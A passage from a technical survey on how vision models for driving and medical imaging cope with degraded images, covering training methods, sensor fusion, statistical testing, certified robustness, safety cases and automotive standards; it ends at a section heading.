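AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image. The modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, lowered ResNet-50's error by 10 points on ImageNet-C and 13 on the ten other corruptions, and raised clean accuracy. The gain carries over to corruptions outside ImageNet-C, although some of the ten may resemble the changes used in training.

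Suppress and Diversify works on the network's first stage of filters. Yang and colleagues found that under noise and fog, a network's internal signals become less stable from layer to layer. When they kept only the half of the first-stage filters that corruption disturbed least, the network lost less accuracy than when they kept the other half. Their method therefore has three steps:

1. During the first five rounds of training, compare the filters' output on clean and corrupted copies of the same images, and store the set of filters with the best score for stability.
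2. Keep the more stable half of that set and discard the rest.
3. Fill the gaps with altered copies of the filters that remain, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their weights. Then train as usual.

The comparison adds about a third of a second to a round of training that takes 38 minutes, and the finished network runs no slower. The main drawback is a loss of accuracy on clean images, which was 1.2 points for ResNet-50.

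The gains carry over to other corruptions less well than those of the modern recipe. Yang and colleagues tried their method in 11 set-ups on the full ImageNet. It reduced the error on ImageNet-C in all 11, but in four of these set-ups, including AugMix, it slightly increased the error on the ten other corruptions.

Real conditions are a harder test, and a large gain on simulated corruptions may not carry over to them. On city street scenes with simulated corruptions, the method raised the score of Mask2Former, a segmentation network, from 40.8 to 47.1. On ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night, the method lowered the same network's score slightly, from 47.1 to 46.9. Across six networks, the change on ACDC ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.8.

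Training on real images taken in bad conditions can help far more, as Sakaridis and colleagues found when they trained HRNet on ACDC's own images. But labelling ACDC took about 13,000 hours, and its images cover only four conditions in one country.

Web pictures are much cheaper to collect, but a large collection doesn't guarantee robustness to new distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues compared nine models trained on the same two billion web pictures. The models' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the artificial distortions, compared with about 10 on other common tests, so their design and later training evidently matter too.

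### A medical example

*RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of two existing versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever a user marks with a few points or a box. In SAM, an encoder turns the image into internal features, and a decoder turns those features into an outline. RobustMedSAM takes its encoder from MedSAM, which was trained on 1.57 million medical images with outlines, and its decoder from RobustSAM, which was trained on corrupted photographs.

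They then trained only the decoder, using pairs of clean and artificially degraded medical images. They trained it to outline the right region in the degraded image while keeping its internal features close to those from the clean one. With point prompts, their model had an average Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) of 0.719 on degraded images from six datasets, compared with 0.613 for SAM.

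Degradation lowered SAM's score by only 0.008, from 0.621 on clean images, so RobustMedSAM had almost no lost performance to recover. RobustMedSAM scored 0.620 on clean images, about 0.1 lower than on degraded ones, probably because its training never directly rewarded a correct outline on a clean image. On clean breast ultrasound scans, it scored 0.610, against SAM's 0.717. Much of its large gain on degraded images may therefore come from medical training or from training on corruptions that matched the test's, rather than from greater robustness.

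The choice of prompt also matters. MedSAM was trained with box prompts and scored only 0.201 with point prompts. With box prompts, it scored 0.801 on degraded images, practically the same as RobustMedSAM's 0.804.

Simulated patient movement in prostate MRI scans is the one clear case where corruption did serious damage and RobustMedSAM repaired it. The movement reduced SAM's score from 0.639 to 0.453, while RobustMedSAM scored 0.779 on the affected scans. On six datasets left out of training, RobustMedSAM's average advantage over SAM shrank to 0.038, and it did worse than SAM on one set of thin retinal vessels. Those datasets test new images rather than new kinds of corruption, so they don't show how the model would perform on a kind of corruption it wasn't trained on.

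### Adapting during use

A model can also adapt after training to the images it receives. The simplest method, which Schneider and colleagues tested, recomputes the network's normalisation statistics from recent images. Other methods also change some of the network's weights, for example to make its predictions more confident or more consistent. None of these methods requires labelled images, which a car on the road does not have.

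Yang and colleagues report results for eight such methods on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. Recomputing the statistics gave 31.5% accuracy, and the best method, RMT, gave 42.2%. Combining RMT with Suppress and Diversify raised accuracy to 44.2%, but the model still misclassified more than half the images.

Adaptation has risks. The model needs several similar images to learn from, but a car can enter a fog bank in seconds. Because these images have no labels, the model may become more confident in its mistakes. Adaptation also changes the model after testing, so engineers have to test the adaptation process as well as the original model.

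### Why a clearer picture may contain no more information

Image restoration is meant to repair a picture before the main model or a clinician uses it. It includes removing fog, noise or blur and reconstructing a medical scan from fewer measurements. A restored picture can help a network trained on clean images because it looks more like those images, and it can make existing detail easier for a person to see.

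Image restoration cannot add information about the scene. Suppose a low-resolution scanner records only the average of each block of four pixels. A smooth patch of tissue with values 20, 20, 20 and 20 has an average of 20. So does a patch with values 10, 10, 10 and 50, where the bright pixel might be a small calcium deposit. The restoration software receives the number 20 in both cases, so it must produce the same picture for both patients.

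Information theorists express this as the data processing inequality:

I(scene; restored picture) ≤ I(scene; recorded data)

Here I is the amount of information one variable gives about the other. The rule assumes that the software receives no other information about this particular scene. A neural network fills in missing detail with whatever its training images make likely. If most of those images show smooth tissue, it may remove a real deposit, and if most show deposits, it may add one to a healthy patient's scan.

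Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, show how convincing such additions can be. The team, from the US Food and Drug Administration, reduced the resolution of a CT image fourfold and used an AI model to restore it. The restored image contained two false loops of bowel and features that looked like plaque. These errors were evident only when the image was compared with the full-resolution original, which a hospital would not normally have.

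They define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. Streaks from an incomplete CT scan do not count, because a radiologist can recognise them and trace them to the scanner. They also cite a 2024 clinical study in which AI reconstruction of a fast MRI scan inserted a false sign of cartilage damage.

The paper's examples mostly concern added features, but it also explains how findings can disappear. Even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities, so a network may not learn to reproduce them. Conventional smoothing can also hide a lesion, but a radiologist who suspects this can turn the smoothing off and look again.

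Several methods reduce the problem. One forces the restored picture to match the scanner's measurements. But in the four-pixel example, both patches match the measured average, so the network can still produce the wrong one. Adding noise during training makes the network more stable but less accurate. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that none of the methods prevents hallucinations.

One recommendation is to test image reconstruction by its effect on a medical task, such as detecting a disease that follow-up later confirms, because a sharper picture may lead to worse diagnoses. A degradation monitor should also check the original image, since the restored one may look good enough to pass.

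### What bad conditions do to each sensor

Lidar times the return of its laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Newer "4D" radars measure an object's distance, direction, height and speed. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) summarises the sensors' usual strengths and weaknesses: cameras supply rich detail but need good visibility, lidar measures shape precisely but works less well in rain and fog, and radar works well in poor visibility.

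| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Gets weaker returns and false ones from droplets | Little affected |
| Rain | Drops and streaks hide parts of the scene | Drops scatter pulses, and wet roads reflect them away | Loses some signal in heavy rain |
| Glare | Bright areas lose all detail | May pick up extra noise from sunlight | Unaffected |
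| Darkness | Gets a weak, noisy signal | Works, because it supplies its own light | Works, because it supplies its own signal |

Fog weakens a lidar signal by the same law that reduces contrast in a camera image. Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice, so the share of its energy that remains is exp(−2αd), where α is the attenuation coefficient and d the distance. At a visibility of 300 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast in the camera image. If the fog weakens laser light equally, a pulse would return from that car with about 14% of its clear-air energy. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, and if that reflection is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a point where there is no object.

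In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues simulate eight lidar corruptions at three severities: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, missing returns from dark vehicles, and a sensor with fewer beams. Their software changes only lidar data, which explains why the camera detector in S2R-Bench has identical scores under Robo3D.

They tested 34 models and found that several newer ones, despite better results on clean data, were less robust than an older baseline. They then changed how the baseline learned to label lidar points. The averages below follow from the share of its clean score that each version kept:

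| Training | Clean score | Average corrupted score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8 | 51.4 |
| Mixing parts of different scenes | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| The same, plus random point removal and a grid of varying size | 68.1 | 61.1 |

Mixing scenes raised both scores by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at about 11 points. Removing random points and varying the grid cut the gap to 7 points but lowered the score on clean data by 1.1 points. Kong and colleagues removed points at random instead of copying the test corruptions, because the pattern of real corruption is hard to predict. The result is therefore better evidence that the gain will carry over, although the test corruptions were still simulated.

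### When fusion helps and when it hurts

Sensor fusion usually turns each sensor's data into features on a shared map, which a network then combines. How much this helps depends heavily on the condition. In Dong and colleagues' tests, BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, lost most of its score in simulated snow, while BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, lost little. In fog, which affects both sensors, BEVFusion still scored higher, but each model kept about 79% of its clean score.

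*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested fusion models with 16 types of camera and lidar corruption. Two affect only the cameras, three only the lidar, and 11 both. Six object detectors kept 55% to 67% of their clean score on average, and four models that map lanes and road edges kept 50% to 56%.

Some single failures had little effect on the detectors' scores. These included losing up to five of the six cameras and losing most of the lidar returns from some objects. When both kinds of failure happened at once, the scores fell sharply, as one would expect if each sensor covers for the other.

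But this protection is uneven. Removing up to 20 of the lidar's beams made the detectors perform much worse even with perfect camera images, so they evidently relied more on lidar than on cameras. Mapping models can depend just as heavily on cameras. With no camera images but perfect lidar data, two of them, MapTR and HIMap, lost 40.0% and 68.9% of their scores, according to *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024). A second sensor therefore may not work as a backup, because the network may never have learned to work without the first.

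*MSC-Bench* also defines its fog levels by visibility in metres. The detectors' scores held steady between 300 and 150 metres and then dropped steeply at 50 metres. Snow was the worst weather for the mapping models, which scored between 19 and 24, compared with 62.5 to 74.3 on clean data.

Adding a degraded sensor can make a detection system worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to detectors that already used lidar and 4D radar, and tested them on K-Radar, a set of real drives in varied weather. The camera helped in normal weather but brought "limited or even negative gains" in bad weather. Snow and rain had covered parts of the lens, and the network still used those parts of the image as evidence.

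Their remedy estimates how reliable each part of the image is. People first label whole images as clean, fully covered or mixed. The network learns from the clean and fully covered images how well camera features should match lidar and radar features at the same place. It then multiplies each camera feature by 0.2 + 0.8R, where R is the feature's estimated reliability from 0 to 1, so a completely unreliable feature keeps a fifth of its strength.

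This improved average precision by up to 7.4 points over the detectors without a camera. The K-Radar test counts only saloon cars, so it doesn't measure how well the detectors find pedestrians. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many fusion studies train and test on the same types of weather, so there is less evidence about how systems perform in weather they did not encounter in training.

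### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla argues for using only cameras because they are cheap enough to fit to every car, millions of cars can then collect examples of rare conditions for training, and different types of sensor can give conflicting signals. The NHTSA investigation of Tesla alone covers over 800 times as many vehicles as Waymo's recall did. The large gain from training on ACDC's images supports the argument that collecting examples of rare conditions helps.

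The third argument is that sensors can disagree, so the car needs a way to resolve conflicts. Suppose a camera causes one false alarm every 10,000 km and a radar causes ten. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it will brake needlessly 11 times over that distance, which can be dangerous with traffic behind. Requiring both to agree would avoid nearly all of these false alarms, but the car would then miss any obstacle that either sensor misses. The *RAF* results show that such conflicts are a real problem and that better fusion can reduce them.

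Critics of the camera-only approach argue that several cameras can all fail for the same reason. In the earlier invented example, two cameras both missed 32 pedestrians in every 10,000 encounters because fog impaired them together. Now replace one camera with a radar that misses 1% of pedestrians in any weather, which is also the camera's average. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the share that both miss is

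0.02 × 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The radar is no better than the camera on average, but it prevents nearly all the joint misses because fog does not impair it. Lidar would provide less protection in fog and more at night.

The public evidence supports the critics on the physics, because radar can often detect an object that fog hides from a camera. It does not show how much safer a Tesla would be with radar, because the studies used research systems and detection scores do not directly predict crashes. A camera-only car could also be safe if it recognised fog and slowed down in time, but it would have to drive more slowly than a car that can detect objects from farther away.

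NHTSA's nine crashes cannot settle the question either without the missing mileage and a matching count for similar cars with radar. Comparing Tesla with Waymo mixes the effect of sensors with the effects of different software, roads and speeds, and of having a driver present. Tesla's move away from radar in 2021 offers a closer comparison, but its software changed over the same period. A fairer test would record foggy drives with every sensor, train one system with radar and one without, and compare when each would brake on the same drives.

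## What evidence would show that a model is robust enough?

To show that a model is robust enough, a developer has to state how much image degradation the model must tolerate, test it on enough independent examples, and explain why the results apply where people will use it. Each of these is difficult. For example, developers often lack a precise requirement, and a test set with hundreds of thousands of images may contain only a few separate scenes.

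### Human vision as the requirement

Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a car, so developers train a model instead of programming rules. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) therefore use people as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the model's either.

They needed one scale for all kinds of change, because the same software setting can affect two images differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a bright one can hide it. Their scale uses VIF, an image-quality score that is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse:

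visual change = 1 − VIF

If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image, the visual change is 0.

Hu and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in eight ways: frost, defocus blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness, contrast and two kinds of colour change. For each alteration, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. About 2,000 people, recruited online, looked at each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount.

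People tolerated a visual change of 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61. Engineers therefore have to measure the limits again for each task and type of image.

A model has to pass two checks within the tolerated range of image changes. Its accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. It must also keep its original answers as often as it does when the change is barely visible. The second check doesn't require correct labels, so a developer can run it on unlabelled road footage.

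None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The models trained on ImageNet came close, losing at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, while those trained on CIFAR-10 lost between 0.8 and 8 points. One CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, a weakness that an accuracy test alone would not have revealed.

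The test was so strict that passing may have been impossible in some cases. ResNet-50 was right on 99.5% of clean images and 99.1% of noisy ones, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass with 95% confidence, the drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. At that uncertainty, a model would have to do about one point better on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible if it gets 99.5% of the clean ones right. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from batches of 50 images, and larger batches would have reduced it. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to current models.

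### Is human vision the right standard?

Hu and colleagues keep human performance as the standard because the short viewing time makes the comparison fairer. They acknowledge that this standard may seem too hard for a model to match, but suggest that models might meet it after training on images that cover the whole tolerated range.

A more serious objection is that human vision may be the wrong standard for safety. People crash in fog because they can't see through it. If fog hides a pedestrian from people, the requirement doesn't apply, even though a car with radar might detect her. A 200-millisecond glance is also very different from watching a road for several seconds. And because the accuracy check compares a model's results on altered images with its own results on the originals, a bad model can pass. In one of Hu and colleagues' worked examples, a model passes by correctly classifying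 a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones.

A model that takes over a task from people should at least cope with image corruptions that don't trouble them. The pathology model that missed tumours in slides with blur that pathologists tolerated would probably fail this test. That failure is especially important to catch because a pathologist looking at the slide would have no reason to suspect a problem. The developer still needs to set requirements specific to the use, such as the distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian in order to stop.

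### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the images in some condition. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. If the model fails once, it takes about 4,700 tests in total. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so testing all of them to this standard takes about 225,000 tests if the model never fails.

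Even 225,000 tests, with 3,000 in each of 75 conditions, do not give 95% confidence in all 75 results at once. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% in every condition has a 5% chance of passing each set of 3,000 tests, so it would pass about four of the 75 sets by luck. Reaching 95% confidence in all 75 results together takes about 7,300 tests per condition, or roughly 550,000 in total. Testing corruptions in pairs would take nearly eight million tests, even at 3,000 per condition, because fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, each with 25 combinations of severity.

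Software can make the 225,000 images from 3,000 clean photographs, because the tests only have to be independent within each condition. The result then applies to simulated corruptions and may not predict how the model performs under real ones. Testing in real fog would take 3,000 separate foggy scenes. The ACDC dataset has about 1,000 foggy images, so even a perfect result would only show a failure rate below 0.3%, assuming the images are independent.

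The right limit on the failure rate also varies with the condition, and a developer can use the risk sum to set a lower limit where failures would do more harm. In the invented risk example, the car failed in one of every 100,000 encounters on clear days. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

#### Why video frames are not separate tests

Consecutive frames of a video show nearly the same thing. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a grey coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, because her coat, the fog and the background have hardly changed. A rough formula for the number of independent tests that a set of frames is worth is

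effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of frames and m is the number in each clip. The correlation ρ measures how closely the results for two frames of the same clip agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same.

Ten clips of ten seconds each, recorded at 30 frames per second, contain 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent, a perfect result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the correlation between frames in the same clip, ρ, is only 0.1, the frames are worth about 97 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten tests, and the limit rises to about 26%. Counting each approach to a pedestrian as one test is safer, with the model failing if it misses the pedestrian for long enough to cause a crash. Approaches on the same foggy morning may still be related, so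 the tests should also cover different days and places.

### What can mathematics prove?

Formal verification can prove that a network gives the same answer at every brightness setting in a range, whereas testing checks only the settings tried. One common method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each internal signal can take as the brightness varies. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no brightness in the range can change the answer. But the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer, so in a large network the proof often fails even when the network would give the right answer.

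Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to large networks. *TSS* (2020) explains that random changes to the input smooth the boundaries between classes, which makes it possible to prove that a small change will not alter the answer. The original method adds noise to the pixels, but a modest change in brightness or a rotation alters too many pixels for that to work. Newer methods randomise the setting instead. For brightness, the steps are:

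1. Make many copies of the image, each with a random brightness shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and choose the class with the most votes.
3. Use the votes to estimate a lower limit, p, on the share that this class would get from an unlimited number of copies.

If p is above 50%, the vote cannot change for any brightness shift smaller than

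R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, with σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the guarantee covers shifts of up to about 0.13. It has a small chance of being wrong, because p comes from a sample. It also applies only to the vote, so a car would have to run the network on many copies of each camera image to benefit from it.

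The proof is relatively simple for brightness and Gaussian blur, because applying either change twice has the same effect as applying a larger one once. Rotation is harder because software has to estimate new pixel values after each turn, so two turns of 5 degrees don't produce exactly the same image as one turn of 10, and the proof has to allow for the estimation error. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the method to defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, but it can guarantee a correct answer on fewer images for these changes than for the simpler ones.

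Robustness to combined changes is also hard to prove. *General Lipschitz* (2023) considers blur, small shifts in position, brightness changes of up to 0.1 and contrast changes of up to 5%, all at once. Its method could prove that the model would be right for only 20% of the test images, and the three methods it was compared with could not handle the combination. There is no proof for the other 80%, though the model may still be right on many of them.

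This kind of proof might work for fog. In the fog equation, adding fog twice with the same atmospheric light has the same effect as adding thicker fog once, as with blur. The proof would require knowing the distance to every object, and it would cover only fog that is equally thick everywhere.

Robustness to snow and glare is much harder to prove because a few settings cannot describe every form they take. A full description of snow would include the position, size and speed of every flake. Glare depends on the position of the sun, the shape of the lens, any dirt on it and how the sensor responds to too much light. A developer could prove that a model is robust to a software filter with one setting for the amount of snow, but the proof would cover only the patterns that the filter can produce. Heavy snow or glare can also hide an object completely, in which case no proof can guarantee that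 the model will detect it.

### From evidence to a safety case

Test results and proofs matter for safety only if they support a claim about the system that people will use. A safety case sets out that claim, the argument for it and the evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for writing the part that covers a machine-learning model. They developed it at the University of York, and it has six stages:

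1. **Scope:** identify how the model could contribute to the system's hazards.
2. **Requirements:** turn those hazards into measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data:** collect examples that cover the conditions of use, and set some aside for verification.
4. **Learning:** train the model, test it and record the reasons for design choices.
5. **Verification:** have people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check the model, using data the developers have not seen.
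6. **Deployment:** test the model inside the complete system, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold in use.

At each stage the developer writes down an argument as well as the evidence, so that an assessor can find the weak points. An invented safety case for a car that may drive in fog could include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At 86 km/h, the car can stop within 60 metres | Braking tests | A wet road |
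| The model detects pedestrians at 60 metres when visibility is at least 150 metres | 3,000 separate encounters in fog without a failure | Fog on the route that differs from fog in the tests |
| The car recognises when visibility falls below 150 metres | Tests of the monitor in real fog | Fog that thickens faster than the monitor can react |
| The car then slows down or stops safely | Tests of the complete car | Traffic close behind |

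Hawkins and colleagues want developers to express results in terms relevant to the conditions of use. They point out that proving a network tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 in one image does little to show how well it will work in rain. For dirt on a lens, they suggest blurring parts of the image and relating how much blur the model tolerates to a practical measure.

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and does not set an acceptable level of risk. If those requirements are too lenient, a developer can follow every stage and still produce a weak safety case.

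### SMIRK, an open example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one in less than four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Another network, part of the "safety cage", compares the detected object with the training images and rejects it if it differs too much from them. If the object passes, the car brakes at full power.

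Borg and colleagues deliberately chose very easy conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves at a constant speed in one direction. The safety case therefore provides no evidence that SMIRK works in fog, rain, snow, low sun or darkness.

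The main hazards are missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but has no chance to counteract sudden braking, so the requirements limit both kinds of error. These are the main results from the verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
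| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per 1,000 images | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Correct detections can't reach 100% because some of the images contain no pedestrian.

The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the limit used in the results is 3%. With the safety cage, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but fails the 1% limit. One figure may be a misprint. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

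SMIRK's detector alone makes too many false detections, so the system needs the safety cage to meet the limit on them. But the cage makes SMIRK miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. Across all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 involved the only man in the verification images, a construction worker. The three figures used in training wore casual or business clothes, so the cage may have rejected him because of his work clothes. A real system with this fault would endanger people who work on roads, even though its average results met the limit.

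The verification set is also much less varied than its 202,712 images of pedestrians suggest, because they come from only 1,848 simulated scenarios, about 110 images for each. All the scenarios use the same three human figures, too few to show how the detector would handle the variety of people on a real road.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios. They chose these from 2,430 combinations of the car's speed and the pedestrian's appearance, position and movement, so that together they covered every pair of settings. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. If the scenarios had been a random sample of encounters, the result would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of them. They were not, so even that figure is only a guide.

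They relied on tests because they considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as their YOLO detector. They also kept the people who verified the model separate from those who developed it, as AMLAS recommends.

Borg and colleagues admit many gaps. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and SMIRK has to distinguish pedestrians only from simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. With the safety cage, the system detected only 78% of pedestrians entering or leaving the picture, and it often missed children more than 80 metres away. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would apply to a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

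An early version of the safety cage examined the whole camera image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not reliably reject the simple shapes, so the team restricted it to the area around the detected object. This removed a possible way to detect weather outside SMIRK's limits. A version for ordinary roads would need such a check, along with new requirements, training images and tests for each type of weather.

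## What do road-vehicle standards and regulators require?

Carmakers generally have to find out where their perception systems fail and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Few rules specify how far away a car must detect objects in fog or low sun. The main safety standards and the UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, let each manufacturer set its own limits and justify them. Some tests specify the light and weather, but they usually require a clear day or a dry night.

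### A camera that works but cannot see

ISO 26262 (2011, revised in 2018) is the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours of operation.

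A camera facing low sun can pass all the checks for malfunctions even though the network misses a pedestrian. The sensor cells saturate and record white, and the processor handles the image as designed. A second camera provides a backup if the first one breaks, but it doesn't protect against glare because both cameras face the same sun.

ISO 26262 covers design faults, but a system that fails to detect a pedestrian may not have a fault that engineers can identify. They can identify one only by comparing the system with its specification, and nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every kind of light. The camera and the network may therefore not have violated any specific requirement.

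ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this gap by covering the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of specification or performance that can cause harm even when no part has broken. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

### Following low sun through ISO 21448

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop. Its camera normally detects pedestrians at 80 metres, but at only 25 metres when it faces a low sun.

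The low sun is the triggering condition, and the camera's short detection range in glare is the functional insufficiency. The hazard is that the car brakes too late for a pedestrian. In this case the car would hit her at about 32 km/h.

The developer then looks for a countermeasure. A sensor that handles a wider range of brightness would reduce the insufficiency, and a radar could compensate for it. The car could also slow to 52 km/h, from which it can stop within 25 metres. Alternatively, the developer could exclude driving into low sun from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the car is designed for. Low sun is easier to anticipate than fog, because software can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time, the place and the car's heading. The car can then slow down before it turns into the glare, although the calculation will not predict reflections from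 wet roads or glass buildings.

#### Choosing an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is a limit on the risk that may remain. ISO 21448 sets no universal figure, so the developer has to choose one and justify it, for example by comparison with human drivers. Suppose careful drivers hit a pedestrian once every 50 million km when driving into low sun, and the developer aims for half that rate, or one collision per 100 million km. To show this with 95% confidence by road driving alone, the vehicle would have to drive about 300 million km into low sun without hitting a pedestrian.

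Testing encounters with pedestrians is more practical. If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 100,000 km of such driving, the car will have 1,000 encounters in 100 million km and may fail in only one of them. About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would show that the car meets this limit. But the result depends on the estimated encounter rate. If pedestrians are in the car's path once every 10,000 km, the same tests support a limit of only one collision per 10 million km, ten times the target rate.

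#### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to test than unknown ones. For example, developers can drive towards a dummy pedestrian on a track with the sun at different heights, then repeat the test with darker clothing on the dummy or a dirty windscreen.

Developers must search for unknown hazardous scenarios. They can drive in varied places or have a simulator combine conditions at random, and may find, for example, that the camera fails when the sun is behind the car and reflects off a lorry ahead. They can also roughly estimate how much they have missed. If 20 kinds of cause appear only once in 1,000 randomly sampled difficult encounters, about 2% of future difficult encounters will probably have an unrecorded cause. This estimate, known as Good–Turing, fails if the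 sample leaves out whole regions or seasons.

After release, the manufacturer has to keep watching for new triggering conditions and respond to them. Waymo did this when it restricted where its cars could drive after one entered a flooded road.

### Standards for AI and for the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard. It covers how to derive requirements for an AI model from the vehicle's safety requirements, how to manage data, how to evaluate properties such as robustness, and how to keep checking the model once it is in use.

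The attention to data is the most useful addition for low sun. A developer needs enough training images taken into the sun, from different roads and seasons. The labels also need care, since annotators may miss a pedestrian hidden by glare. *ACDC*'s annotators had a clear picture of the same place, but such a picture can't reveal a pedestrian who was there only when the glare image was taken. After retraining, the developer has to test other conditions again, because performance may have fallen in some of them.

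UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards and possible gaps that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. An independent assessor must assess the safety case. Like AMLAS, UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection range.

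UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. If the case depends on detecting pedestrians at 40 metres in low sun, the manufacturer could count how often the car first detects one at a shorter distance. A high count would be evidence against the claim, even if no one had been hurt yet.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented UN regulators with research that used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that summarises vehicle regulations and working papers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. In bad visibility, however, a car can calculate either measure only for vehicles it has detected.

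These standards are generally voluntary unless a law or a contract requires a company to follow them.

### The UN rules of June 2026

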